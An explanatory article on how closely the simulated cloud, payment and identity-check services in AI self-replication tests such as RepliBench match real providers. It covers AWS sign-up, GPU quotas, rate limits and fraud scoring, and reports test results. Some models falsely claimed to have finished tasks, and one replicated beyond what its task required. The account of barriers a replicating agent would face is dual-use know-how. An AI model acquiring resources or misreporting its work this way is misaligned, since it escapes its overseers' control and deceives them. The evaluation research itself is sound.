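# How closely mock cloud, bank and identity-verification services in AI agent tests match the real ones

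## Why agent tests use simulated services, and what fidelity means

Several research groups test whether an AI system could obtain money, accounts and computing power without human help. These tests often use software that imitates a cloud provider, a payment firm or an identity check instead of the real service. The results apply to the real world only to the extent that the software behaves like the service it replaces.

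### Agents and replication

An AI agent is a language model connected to an ordinary program, called a scaffold, that lets it act on a computer. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the evaluation group METR, describes the basic loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes its next action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model sees, and prompts the model for the next one. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or gets stuck.

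*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can go on replicating across the internet. Kinniment and colleagues had earlier divided a slightly wider ability into parts: making money, using it to get computing power, installing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and its scaffold on new machines, and changing strategy when one fails. They left out stealing the weights from the developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights leaked.

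*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication more narrowly, as deploying a working copy of the weights, code and runtime environment onto other machines without supervision. Its experiment gives the agent the tools for controlling a cluster. The experiment includes no sellers, so there are no banks or sign-up forms to simulate.

The wider definition of replication involves cloud, bank and identity-verification services. A large model needs specialised hardware, which is usually rented from a cloud provider. (An agent could also steal it, but that calls for different defences.) To open an account with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a customer gives an email address and contact details, accepts a customer agreement, adds a valid payment method and enters a code received by phone. The payment method comes from a financial firm, and financial firms run know-your-customer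 (KYC) checks to establish who their customers are. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing such checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider among the skills that replication would take. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents often failed to register with services such as email providers, and for most tasks they gave the agents working credentials.

### Why testers stay off live services

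The first reason for using simulated services is that agents acting on live ones can affect people outside the test. Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents access to the real web, but a human overseer reviewed many of the actions that had side effects, and in a phishing task the overseers redirected the agent's emails to themselves and played the victim. This requires a person to watch the run. Without one, an agent can do harm that a reset can't undo, and Scientific American has reported that activity by agents under test at AISI reached real outsiders. Even office work that looks harmless carries this risk. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gives irreversible errors as a reason for keeping its agents away from live email and file storage.

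Contracts and law also limit testing on real services. A tester whose agent opens cloud accounts under invented names accepts the provider's terms using false information. Presenting a forged identity document to a real bank is a crime in most countries, whether a person or a program made the forgery. A government institute has especially little leeway to run such tests.

Agent tests use simulated services partly because real ones take a lot of work to run, mostly in setting them up again for each test. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a realistic Gmail inbox would require hundreds of Google accounts for each person running the benchmark, and a reset before every run. They used real remote services for some tasks and replaced others, including email, with open-source software on their own machines. *SafeSearch* (2025), a test of AI search tools, reduces the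 repeated work by creating its simulated web pages once and reusing them for every model.

Finally, live services change, and they can block agents. Changes to a live service's pages, parameters or rules after someone has built a test or a stand-in around them are called interface drift. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of 153 rebuilt websites, reports on two benchmarks that run on the open web. In WebVoyager, 22% of the tasks were out of date because the sites had changed, and in Online-Mind2Web, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *TimeWarp* (2026) says that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, will probably become more restrictive.

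Most benchmarks are meant to measure whether an agent can do a task such as booking a flight, and a site that blocks all software interferes with that measurement. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of online shops, points out that when an agent fails on a live site, the cause may be the agent's limits or the site's refusal to let it in, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Simulation removes the second cause. But if the question is whether an agent could set itself up on rented servers, the site's refusal is part of the answer. A test without it still shows how well the agent can complete the sign-up process, but not whether a real provider would accept it.

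### One request, four kinds of service

Suppose an agent sends a request to start one mid-sized server and charge it to the agent's account.

A *mock* is a stand-in that returns prepared or simplified responses. For example, when an agent asks to start a server, a mock returns only an invented server number and the word "running". If the agent then asks for a list of its servers, the list may well be empty because the mock kept no record.

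An *emulator* keeps its own state and is designed to follow the real service's published API, the documented set of requests and replies. When an agent asks a cloud emulator to create a server, the emulator records the server in a database without starting a real machine. The server appears when the agent lists its servers and disappears when the agent shuts it down. If the agent requests a server type that doesn't exist, the emulator returns the documented error code. The tester can save the database and restore it to run the same test repeatedly.

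A *provider sandbox* is a test mode run by the provider itself, with no real money, identity or resource involved. AWS has a small version of this for EC2, its server-rental service. A request marked as a dry run starts no server, and if the caller has the right permissions, AWS returns a code meaning that the request would otherwise have succeeded. The reply comes from AWS's own software, so no outsider had to guess what it would be. But the caller needs valid AWS credentials, so a dry run begins after the sign-up stage, which matters a lot for replication.

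The *live service* is the production platform that real customers use. When an agent asks it to start a server, either the server starts and charges begin, or the request fails, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how the agent wrote it. For example, any EC2 request can return the error AuthFailure, for which AWS advises customers to check, among other things, that their credit card details are correct. Any request can also return Blocked, which means the account is currently blocked, and AWS advises the customer to contact support.

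*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) uses another classification, sorting safety tests by where the software runs, from tools simulated inside the test program, through services in containers and virtual machines, to real online services. In one test it lists, LivePI, an agent used live mail, chat, web and wallet services under the testers' control, so live testing does happen when the testers own the accounts. But where a service runs is a poor guide to its fidelity, because a service in its own container can be a careful emulator or a mock with a login page.

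### The four parts of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulated service's responses match the live service's, given the same actions in the same state. Splitting it into four parts is helpful because a simulated service can match the live one well on one part and not at all on another.

Responses are the visible part of a simulated service, such as its pages, fields and error codes. They can be wrong in how they look or how they work. In a pilot study of 26 rebuilt sites for *WebHarbor*, 13 had visual defects, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as dead buttons. Human reviewers caught problems that the coding agents had missed. The project also rebuilds only what its tasks need, which is sensible because nobody can rebuild all of Amazon. Such a site therefore contains the route to success but refuses requests only in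 the ways its builders thought of. The direct way to check responses is *differential testing*, which means sending the same requests to the simulated and live services and comparing the results.

Each response depends on hidden state, the records that the service checks before it answers. One example is a *quota*, a cap on the resources an account may use, which is often low for new accounts. AWS also warns that a phone number already associated with another AWS account may cause problems that prevent verification. Two sign-up attempts with identical entries can therefore end differently because of earlier events. Li, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting state also changes how hard a task is for the agent. For example, a folder with ten mixed files is harder to work in than a folder with one, under nearly the same instructions.

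Timing covers delays, outages and *rate limits*, which cap the number of requests a service accepts in a given time. AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors* explains that EC2 limits requests separately for each account and each region. The same page covers eventual consistency, which means that a change to a large system takes a while to show everywhere, so a server created a moment ago may be missing from the next reply. Most test environments leave all this out and always answer instantly. When *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) added common website failures to three existing benchmarks, success rates dropped significantly.

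The last part is how the service assesses the customer making a request. A *fraud score* is a provider's estimate, based on many signals, of how likely an account or payment is to be fraudulent. An *account review* is a hold during which staff or software decide whether an account may operate. KYC checks also belong here, and often include a *liveness check*, which tests whether a face image comes from a living person present at the time of capture. With all of these mechanisms, the same correctly written request gets different treatment depending on the customer, and a mock cannot reproduce that by matching response formats alone.

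*ClawsBench* shows that a simulated service can match the real one closely on the first part of fidelity and poorly on the last. Li, Choe and colleagues built stand-ins for Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack. (They call them mocks, but the services keep full state, which makes them emulators.) They checked the responses with unusual care, comparing them with request-and-response pairs recorded from real accounts, and found 11 recurring classes of bug and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. But the services have no rate limits, realistic delays or concurrent users, and they return a warning that authentication is disabled, so they treat every caller the same.

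That warning changed the scores. One model, GPT-5.4, responded to it by refusing 39 runs across 21 tasks under one scaffold, but continued under another scaffold that gave the same warning. A gap in the fourth part therefore also affected the first.

Engineers who train robots in simulators have long called the loss in performance between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language-model agents. It defines the gap as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where π is how the agent chooses actions, ψ_s is its score in simulation and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in reality. The paper attributes the gap to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, what those actions lead to, and how success is rewarded. A service's refusal of a request as suspicious would fall under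 the third category, where the paper's own examples are timeouts and partial failures. Such a refusal differs from a timeout because trying again usually clears a timeout but may well increase suspicion.

### Errors in two directions, and ten attempts

A *lenient mismatch* occurs when the stand-in accepts something the live service would refuse, such as a payment card that no bank issued. A *strict mismatch* occurs when the stand-in refuses something the live service would accept, such as a valid but rarely used setting that the stand-in's builders never implemented. Lenient mismatches make agents look more capable than they would be in real use, and strict ones make them look less capable. A test can contain both kinds, and their effects on the score can cancel out, so a gap G near zero does not prove fidelity.

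AISI reports replication results as *pass@10*, the probability that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10, and an agent that succeeds on about 7% of single attempts already reaches 50%. Independence is a fair assumption when the tester restores a clean copy of the environment before each attempt, but a poor one for a live provider that keeps records, because a failed first attempt may leave behind a blocked account or a phone number already in use. The measure can therefore overstate an agent's chance of success against real services. It can also understate it, since a real replicating agent would not be limited to ten attempts.

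*WebChoreArena* (2025) provides some evidence of how agents' scores differ between simulated and live sites, though only for ordinary browsing chores. It compares three models on its simulated sites and on 70 tasks on real ones. GPT-5 scored 48.3% in simulation and 31.4% live, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% and 24.3%, and GPT-4o scored 3.4% and 5.7%. The models ranked in the same order in both settings, but the two stronger models scored lower on live sites. This drop can't be attributed to fidelity alone, because the two sets of tasks were different and many of the real sites blocked the agents.

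Renting servers and opening bank accounts are harder cases than browsing because the provider has money at stake and reasons to look closely at strangers. The evidence has to show whether the live service would accept the same actions from the same unknown customer when the simulated service accepts them, and whether it would also stop the agent when the simulated service does.

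## What the replication tests simulated, and what agents achieved

RepliBench tests both of these harder cases, renting servers and passing a financial firm's identity check, using simulations of the companies involved. The AI Security Institute announced the benchmark on 22 April 2025 and has since used it to track how models improve. Its scores make up much of the public evidence on whether agents could obtain accounts and computing power.

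### From a fault tree to 20 families of tasks

AISI designed the benchmark by adapting fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An analyst puts an unwanted event at the top of a diagram, writes below it what must happen for the event to occur, and breaks down each of those conditions until they are small enough to examine separately. Here the unwanted event is an AI system replicating across the internet, and the conditions at the bottom are tests.

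The tree has four main branches. An agent would have to obtain the model's weights, obtain money or computing power, install working copies on new machines, and keep control of those machines for a long time without coming back under human control. Kinniment and colleagues' 2023 list left out theft of the weights, so this test is broader. The branches end in 20 evaluations, which AISI also calls task families, and some have easier and harder variants. The total number of tasks is unclear because the text of the announcement gives 65 and the caption under the diagram gives 86, with no explanation.

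AISI describes five of the families in its announcement. Two of them, signing up for AWS and passing a KYC check, involve outside companies. In a third, the agent has to move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength. In Recursive Replication, the agent has to install a copy of itself on another machine, and the test then measures whether the copy can do the same. In Command & Control, the agent has to follow a fixed specification to build a system for directing a network of machines.

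The benchmark tests these components separately, never as a whole sequence. AISI presents the scores as evidence for inability-based safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. If the tree is right and a model can't do all of the tasks, the model probably can't replicate. AISI doesn't claim that a model that can do all of them can replicate. The safety argument still holds if a simulated service is a bit too easy, because a model that fails the easy version would presumably fail the real one too. Once models start passing, the argument no longer works, and the difficulty of the real service matters much more.

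### What AISI has published about the simulated services

AISI ran the tasks using Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, in a sandboxed environment, meaning one isolated for safety rather than a provider sandbox. It used simulated versions of external services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, "where possible", so some tasks may have used a real service or none at all. The announcement doesn't list any such tasks.

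In the AWS task, the agent has to sign up for an account, which includes simulated verification by email and text message. Such verification normally shows that a customer controls the email address and phone number on the form. In the simulated version, the test software sends the messages, so the task measures whether an agent can carry out a multi-step registration across a web page, an inbox and a phone. Agents in 2023 mostly lacked this skill. The task doesn't test whether AWS would accept the phone number. The real sign-up also asks for a valid payment method, which AISI's one-sentence description of the task doesn't mention, though the simulated version may well include it.

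In the identity task, the agent must provide a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document, which then go to what AISI calls a "simple" KYC system. Little else about the system is public. The announcement doesn't specify whether the system compares the two faces, checks the document for signs of forgery, looks up the name, or does some combination of these. Real identity checks often require more than two still images.

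The benchmark also simulates people, and some of the money-making tasks involve persuading them to hand over money. The announcement doesn't specify whether a script, another language model or a member of staff plays these people. The choice could change the results a lot, because a language model may be easier or harder to persuade than a person.

Set against the four parts of fidelity, the gaps in the public record are large. Neither the announcement nor the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes:

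- the error codes that the simulated services return, or whether they ever decline a payment
- any rate limits, delays or outages
- any quotas, or any memory of an agent's earlier attempts
- any fraud score or account review
- how the test decides that a sign-up or an identity check has succeeded

The services may still have had these features. The announcement is a summary that refers readers to a longer technical paper, and AISI writes in the *Trends Report* that it has withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is sensible for a task about forged identity documents, but it means that a reader of the announcement and the report can't tell whether the AWS stand-in is a mock or an emulator, or whether its mismatches are mostly lenient or mostly strict. Listing the reasons each simulated service can reject an agent would partly fix this, and probably wouldn't help a criminal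 much.

### The results of April 2025

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best one, which the announcement doesn't name, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given the hardest variants. With ten attempts allowed, the 50% threshold is fairly low. The announcement doesn't list which families fell below it when the tasks got harder. The result would look quite different if AWS sign-up was among them than if only the security tasks were.

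The models did well on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They navigated the websites of computing providers, chose servers of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success with the simulated people. They did worse at getting past the more realistic protections around model weights, setting up agents that would keep running, and keeping access to machines afterwards.

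A provider's website counts as a well-defined interface because it has forms, menus and prices, and its pages usually show what to do next. The real AWS website is also like this, so an agent that can use a careful copy can probably use the original. Being able to use the website does not mean AWS would accept the agent as a customer.

Every model failed the identity check completely. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers in traditional finance without human help. That inference is sound if the real check is at least as hard as the simple mock one, which seems likely. Many of the documents the models produced were crude, and one shown in the announcement looks like a drawing of an identity card.

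Developers released better image generators after the evaluation, and AISI predicted that scores on the identity task would rise substantially with later models. If better images would be enough to change the result, then image quality was the main obstacle in the simulated check. A bank that also relied on other evidence would not become easier to satisfy at the same rate. The complete failure in 2025 and a possible future success would therefore both be mainly results about image generation, and would reflect access to banking only to the extent that the simulated check resembles the bank's.

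Some of the failures had little to do with the simulated services. AISI found that some models claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, submitted incomplete work, stopped early despite instructions not to, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A few noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues had a human overseer override refusals, because they wanted to measure what agents could do rather than what they were inclined to do. In the phishing run they describe in detail, the overseer did this ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions. If RepliBench counted runs with such behavior as failures, as the announcement suggests, its scores underestimate ability to some extent.

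### The rise from under 5% to over 60%

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks RepliBench results over time. The best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5% across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. The UK government announced the report in a press release of 18 December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

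These percentages aren't directly comparable with April's results. According to the appendix of the *Trends Report*, AISI normally runs each task ten times and averages the success rate, so a model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 30%. Under pass@10, a model with a 30% chance on each independent attempt would score 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. An average above 60% is therefore a stronger result than a direct comparison with the earlier numbers suggests. The average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across evaluations. A model could reach 64% by succeeding every time on 7 of 11 equally weighted evaluations and never on the other 4.

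That possibility matters here because AISI doesn't name the 11 evaluations. It says they cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto machines and persisting there. Money isn't listed, although it appears in other results in the same document. The 11 may or may not include the identity check, which every model failed in April. If they don't, the rise to 60% leaves out a barrier AISI had considered one of the most significant.

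The *Trends Report* also gives results by area for the five best models in the third quarter of 2025. As in the spring, the models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to replicate onto machines and keep access to them. AISI gives no separate score for the identity check, so these results don't show whether the predicted improvement had happened, because a good average for money could come from cryptocurrency tasks alone.

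The agents scored highest in the early stages, which are also the ones that depend most on simulated outside companies. A tester can use real machines and software to test whether an agent can install software on a network, but has to simulate AWS's fraud department. The agents may have done better in the early stages because filling in forms and choosing servers is easier than building a system that survives for weeks, which fits the rest of the evidence on agents. The simulated companies may also have been more accommodating than real ones. Both explanations could be true, and the published scores aren't enough to separate their effects.

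The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledges that the tasks are simplified versions of the corresponding real-world actions, that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting, and that current models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, partly because the controlled tests may not reflect delays, costs and difficulties in connecting systems.

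Real replication would also require an agent to complete several steps in a row undetected. If an agent had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4). Real stages are unlikely to be independent. An account that looks suspicious at sign-up may attract attention again when it rents its first large server, which would make the odds worse, but an agent that can retry a failed stage would do better than 13%.

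The scores may also be too low, because AISI often can't fine-tune the models it tests, doesn't give them the maximum computing time to think, and doesn't always build a scaffold suited to the task. These limits affect how well the agent performs, while the simplifications affect how hard the task is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to be equal.

The available scores end in the third quarter of 2025. Searches in October 2026 found no RepliBench scores for models released in 2026, but such scores may exist, because the searches didn't cover system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models. Scores rose so fast between 2023 and 2025 that the 60% is not a reliable guide to current models.

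### Tests without companies

Other replication tests have more recent results, but in most of them the agent has nothing to buy. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of an online service running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed by widely used software for starting and stopping programs. The agents had access to the cluster from the start. Replicating meant starting more copies of their own service on it, for example to keep response times down when traffic rose.

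In that scenario, Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than the task required in every trial, while Claude never did. Zhang and colleagues designed the test to find out whether agents would replicate more than they should when nobody had told them to. The cluster software is real, so the technical part of the test is probably quite realistic. But a 100% replication rate in this test and a high score on RepliBench's AWS task measure different things.

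The experiment in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) involves outside companies even less. The system copies the full parameters of a model that runs locally, and the copy can survive on a local network with no external connection, so there is no seller who could refuse it.

In other tests, agents take over machines that belong to someone else. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate in one such test, by the security group Palisade Research, rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The target computers were weakly defended, and the testers had pointed them out to the agents. The results matter here mainly because they raise doubt about whether a replicating agent would need to deal with cloud providers and banks at all.

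How much the fidelity of simulated banks matters seems to depend on the size of the model being tested. Palisade's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than the models in the experiment. Such equipment is mostly in data centres, whose owners have good reason to watch it closely, so renting remains a plausible way for a large model to get it. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices, though slowly, with the number of copies taking days to double. Their estimate rests on simplified evaluations and assumes that small models keep improving at their historical rate. If the estimate is right, a bank's identity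 check would do little to stop a small model, and the fidelity of simulated banks would matter mainly for tests of large ones.

### Real companies with a person in between

The earliest of these studies involved real companies. For each of their 12 tasks, Kinniment and colleagues wrote one set of instructions for the agent and three for the human overseer, covering what to prepare beforehand, when to step in during the run, and how to judge the outcome. The preparation included the accounts that came with most tasks, such as AWS and Twilio, a service for making phone calls. For the phishing task, it included an email account and a debit card. A person had therefore done most of the work of opening accounts and arranging payment before the agent started.

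Contact with people was partly real and partly acted. In the phishing task, the overseers played the victim, a real student who had agreed to take part. Unlike software with prepared responses, a person can react sensibly to whatever the agent writes. But two overseers may react differently to the same email, which makes scores harder to compare.

OpenAI gave outside researchers a version of GPT-4 before its release, and Kinniment and colleagues built one of their four agents on it. The GPT-4 System Card discusses their work with this version.

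The agents completed very little. At least one agent succeeded on each of four tasks: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call, listing news articles and looking up a fact on Wikipedia. In another task, agents were given a working AWS account and told to install a language model on a rented server. The most successful agent started a large server and downloaded some relevant code, which counted as a partial success. Another failed because it didn't consider using a smaller server. In a related task, one agent wrongly concluded that it could not create the key it needed to log in, and another couldn't work out why its server wouldn't start and kept repeating the same failing commands. Two years later, RepliBench found that models were good at choosing servers of the right size. The models had improved greatly by then, but RepliBench also used a simulation instead of the real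 AWS, so the comparison is limited evidence of how much better agents had become at using AWS itself.

Kinniment and colleagues describe two cases in which an agent encountered a live website's defences. In the first, during the phishing task, an agent tried to register with two web hosting companies. It filled in the first company's form, but a security check then deterred it. At the second company, it got stuck clicking the wrong part of the page. In the other case, a site presented a CAPTCHA and the human overseer ended the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches but did not finish the task. The first case shows that a live service can interrupt a registration after an agent has completed the form, but two cases, one of them cut short by a person, cannot show how often real companies would have stopped these agents.

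## What providers' documents say about signup, payment and account review

Cloud providers' customer help pages describe much of their routine checking, which the two interrupted registrations from 2023 don't show. AWS's pages cover the whole path from registration to running a server with the graphics processors (GPUs) that a large model needs. Google and Microsoft may set different limits and ask for different information.

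Help pages are limited evidence because they give rules and error messages, and AWS's pages don't give the share of applicants it rejects. A check that stops one customer in a thousand looks the same in the documentation as one that stops half.

### Registration

AWS has two ways to sign up. The older one starts with the email address, contact details, payment method and phone code already described. AWS also verifies the billing address and sometimes adds a CAPTCHA. The customer then chooses a support plan and waits for an email confirming that the account is active.

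Software carries out these checks, but people can get involved when one fails. AWS tells customers who can't complete the phone check to open a support case, and its staff can then help them activate the account manually. An older AWS help page, *When I attempt to phone-verify my account, I get an error* (2016), covers customers who entered the wrong code too many times. They were told during sign-up that their registration could not proceed, and support staff then contacted them and tried to verify the account. The limit on attempts may have changed since then.

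A simulated phone check that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" leaves out the conversation with support. It could be too strict, because support staff might have activated the account after a failed code, or too lenient, because it might allow unlimited guesses. The live service also records failed codes, and a benchmark that resets between attempts loses that record.

The checks also depend on where the customer lives. AWS requires customers with an address in India to enter their card's security code and, depending on their bank, a one-time password. It charges them two rupees and refunds the money after verification. A mock service modelled on the American form would include none of these steps.

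AWS has so far opened its newer signup process to only some customers. They can start with an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. They then enter a name, a code sent to their email address, a password and their contact details. The published steps don't include a phone code, although AWS may still ask for one in some cases.

With this method, a customer needs an account at another company before signing up for AWS. A faithful simulation would therefore have to include that company's login and its reasons for refusing or suspending users. RepliBench's AWS task, which simulates email and text messages, is closer to the older method. A tester updating the task would have to choose which method to copy, or copy both.

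### The payment card and the wait for activation

AWS asks for a credit or debit card to verify that the account is authentic and prevent fraud. When a customer adds a card, AWS sends the card's bank an authorisation request for one dollar, which shows whether the card is valid and whether anyone has reported it lost or stolen. AWS doesn't collect the dollar, and the entry usually disappears from the customer's statement within three to five business days.

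A bank uses its own records to answer an authorisation request. A mock without those records can check that a card number has the right number of digits, but it can't check whether a bank issued the card. Authorisation is still quite a basic check. It shows that the card works, and the billing address gives a little more evidence about whether the person using it is the cardholder.

AWS's newer sign-up process doesn't always require payment details at first, and AWS doesn't charge customers on the free plan until they move to a paid one. Customers who don't qualify for the free plan have to provide payment details and start on the paid plan. The sign-up instructions don't explain what makes a customer ineligible. A mock could easily offer both plans, but its builders would have to guess which customers qualify for the free one.

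Activation usually takes minutes, but AWS warns that it can take up to 24 hours. If it takes longer, AWS advises customers to verify their payment information, look for emails asking for more information, contact their bank if necessary, and contact support if the problem continues. Beyond mentioning these emails, the sign-up instructions don't describe an account review. They don't give the grounds for requesting more information or specify whether software or staff make the decision.

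Answering a request for more information is a different kind of task for an agent than filling in a form. The agent has to notice the email, perhaps hours later, work out what AWS is asking for, and have a truthful or at least convincing answer. If AWS asks for identity documents, the problem is similar to the KYC task that every model failed in April 2025. A simulated AWS that immediately activates every account leaves out this part of the process.

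### The quota for GPU servers

An active account doesn't automatically come with access to GPUs. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, the company sets default quotas for each region (a geographical group of data centres) when a customer creates an account. A request that would exceed the quota fails.

AWS measures these quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs), a unit of computing capacity. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists the defaults for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate version of the service for Europe. They apply to servers rented by the second:

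- 5 vCPUs for standard servers
- 0 for both main families of GPU servers, called G and P
- 0 for servers with AWS's own AI chips

A customer with these quotas can run a small ordinary server but can't start any GPU server, however much money they have. The defaults may differ in other versions of AWS. In any region, AWS may also give new or little-used accounts quotas below the default.

In *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a question on AWS's help forum, a customer reports that AWS refused to start a GPU server because the account's "current vCPU limit" was 0. The customer had opened the account a few hours earlier and completed verification. They thought that being willing to pay should be enough, since the server wasn't part of the free plan. According to the reply, zero is the default limit for G servers, and the customer could request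 an increase.

The size of the increase a customer needs depends on the server. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* lists the model the forum customer wanted at 4 vCPUs, so a quota of 8 allows two of these servers, and a customer who wants three has to request 12. A much larger GPU server on the same page uses 192 vCPUs. Each request covers only one region. AWS recommends that customers testing several types of server describe their intended use, including which types they will test and whether they will run them at the same time.

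A language model can easily write such a description, but AWS might not believe it. AWS doesn't explain how much the description counts or who reads it. It says its support team may approve, deny or partly approve an increase, and the change may take a couple of days to take effect.

A program can follow the progress of a request through a status field. AWS's *RequestedServiceQuotaChange* (2019) defines its values:

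- *Pending* means that AWS is reviewing the request.
- *Case opened* means that the request has become a support case, and the customer should follow it there.
- *Approved* means that the increase has been granted.
- *Denied* and *not approved* both mean that the quota system can't approve the request, and the customer should ask support for details.
- *Case closed* means that the support case has ended, and the customer has to read the correspondence to find out the result.
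- *Invalid request* covers a technical error in requests about a single resource.

An emulator could copy all of these values, since they are public. It could also start each account with a GPU quota of zero and make the agent wait two simulated days. This would be a big improvement on a mock that starts any server on request. But its builders would still have to invent the rule for choosing between approval and denial, and an agent's result could depend entirely on that rule.

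Quotas also depend on an account's history. AWS automatically raises the quotas for these servers as customers use them, so an established account may already have capacity that a new one would have to request. A tester who gives an agent an established account may therefore make the task easier without realising it.

Accounts opened through AWS's newer sign-up process can rent ordinary servers but can't buy Capacity Blocks, which are advance reservations of GPU servers for a fixed period. Customers who want Capacity Blocks have to activate AWS's advanced features or use the older sign-up process.

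### Starting the server

A request to start a server can fail because of a rate limit or a hardware shortage, even when the account has a sufficient quota. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes the rate limit as a token bucket. Each account has a bucket of tokens in each region, and every request uses one token. The bucket refills at a steady rate until it is full. If it is empty when a request arrives, AWS returns the error RequestLimitExceeded.

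In a May 2026 copy of the documentation for its Chinese regions, AWS gives most read-only requests a bucket of 100 tokens and a refill rate of 20 per second. A badly written script that checks 30 times a second whether a server is ready would empty a full bucket in 10 seconds, because it uses 10 more tokens per second than the refill adds. A language model that sends one request every few seconds will never reach this limit, but a script it writes might.

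Starting servers has a second limit, based on the number of servers requested. A 2024 copy for the Chinese regions, also titled *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, lists a bucket of 1,000 and a refill rate of 2 per second, so a customer could start 1,000 servers at once and two more every second after that. A GPU quota of zero would stop a new account long before this limit mattered. A simulated sign-up is probably only slightly easier without rate limits, but it is much easier without quotas.

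A customer trying to start a server can also get an InsufficientInstanceCapacity error, which means AWS has run out of machines. Any customer could get this error, regardless of how much AWS trusts them.

Each of these errors calls for a different response. After a rate-limit error, the agent should wait briefly and retry, waiting longer each time the error recurs. After a quota error, retrying is useless until AWS approves an increase. When hardware is short, the agent can wait or choose another type of server or another region. A mock that returns a single generic error message can't test whether an agent knows the difference. This skill is worth testing because one of Kinniment and colleagues' agents in 2023 kept repeating commands that had failed.

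AWS estimates that account activation can take up to a day and a quota increase a couple of days. A new customer might therefore wait about three days for a GPU server even if AWS approved everything. A test that lasts a few hours can include these delays only by speeding up the simulated clock. The delays may not stop an agent that can wait, but it would need to keep running somewhere else, remember its requests and check back later.

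### How fraud scoring works

AWS's help pages say that AWS asks for a card partly to prevent fraud, but they don't mention a fraud score. Many online businesses use such scores to prevent fraud.

The provider first collects signals, such as the card's history, the country of the network connection, the age of the email address and how the customer moves through the form. No single signal proves much, because a travelling customer, for example, will connect from an unexpected country. A statistical model therefore compares the combination of signals with past cases and estimates the probability *p* that the account is fraudulent.

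The provider then needs a threshold. Suppose that accepting a fraudulent customer costs it an amount *F*, and turning away an honest one costs it *H* in lost business. Accepting an applicant has an expected cost of *pF*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusing is cheaper when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *F*).

For example, using invented figures, if *H* is $100 and *F* is $500, the provider should refuse applicants whose probability of fraud is above about 17%. GPU servers are expensive, so a fraudulent customer could run up a much larger bill on them. If that raises *F* to $9,900 and *H* stays the same, the threshold for GPU access falls to 1%. An applicant with a 5% probability of fraud would then get an ordinary account but no GPUs.

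This may be part of why AWS opens accounts within minutes but sets GPU quotas to zero. Other possible reasons are that low quotas protect customers from accidental bills and help a provider share out scarce hardware.

Fraud is rare in most businesses, so even a good fraud score flags many honest people. If 200 of 10,000 applicants are fraudulent, a score that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the others will flag 180 fraudulent applicants and 294 honest ones. About 62% of the people flagged are therefore honest. A stricter threshold would catch more fraud, but the business would also lose more customers.

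Account review can reduce both kinds of error. The provider automatically accepts accounts with low scores and refuses those with very high ones, and it holds the rest for review. Reviews cost money and annoy honest customers, so the provider has a reason to keep this group small.

Providers keep the details of their scoring rules secret because fraudsters would use them to avoid detection. They also update the model as fraud changes, so even if a tester obtained a correct copy of the rules, it would gradually go out of date, and nobody outside the provider would know when. The data the model learns from is incomplete, because a provider rarely finds out whether a customer it refused was honest.

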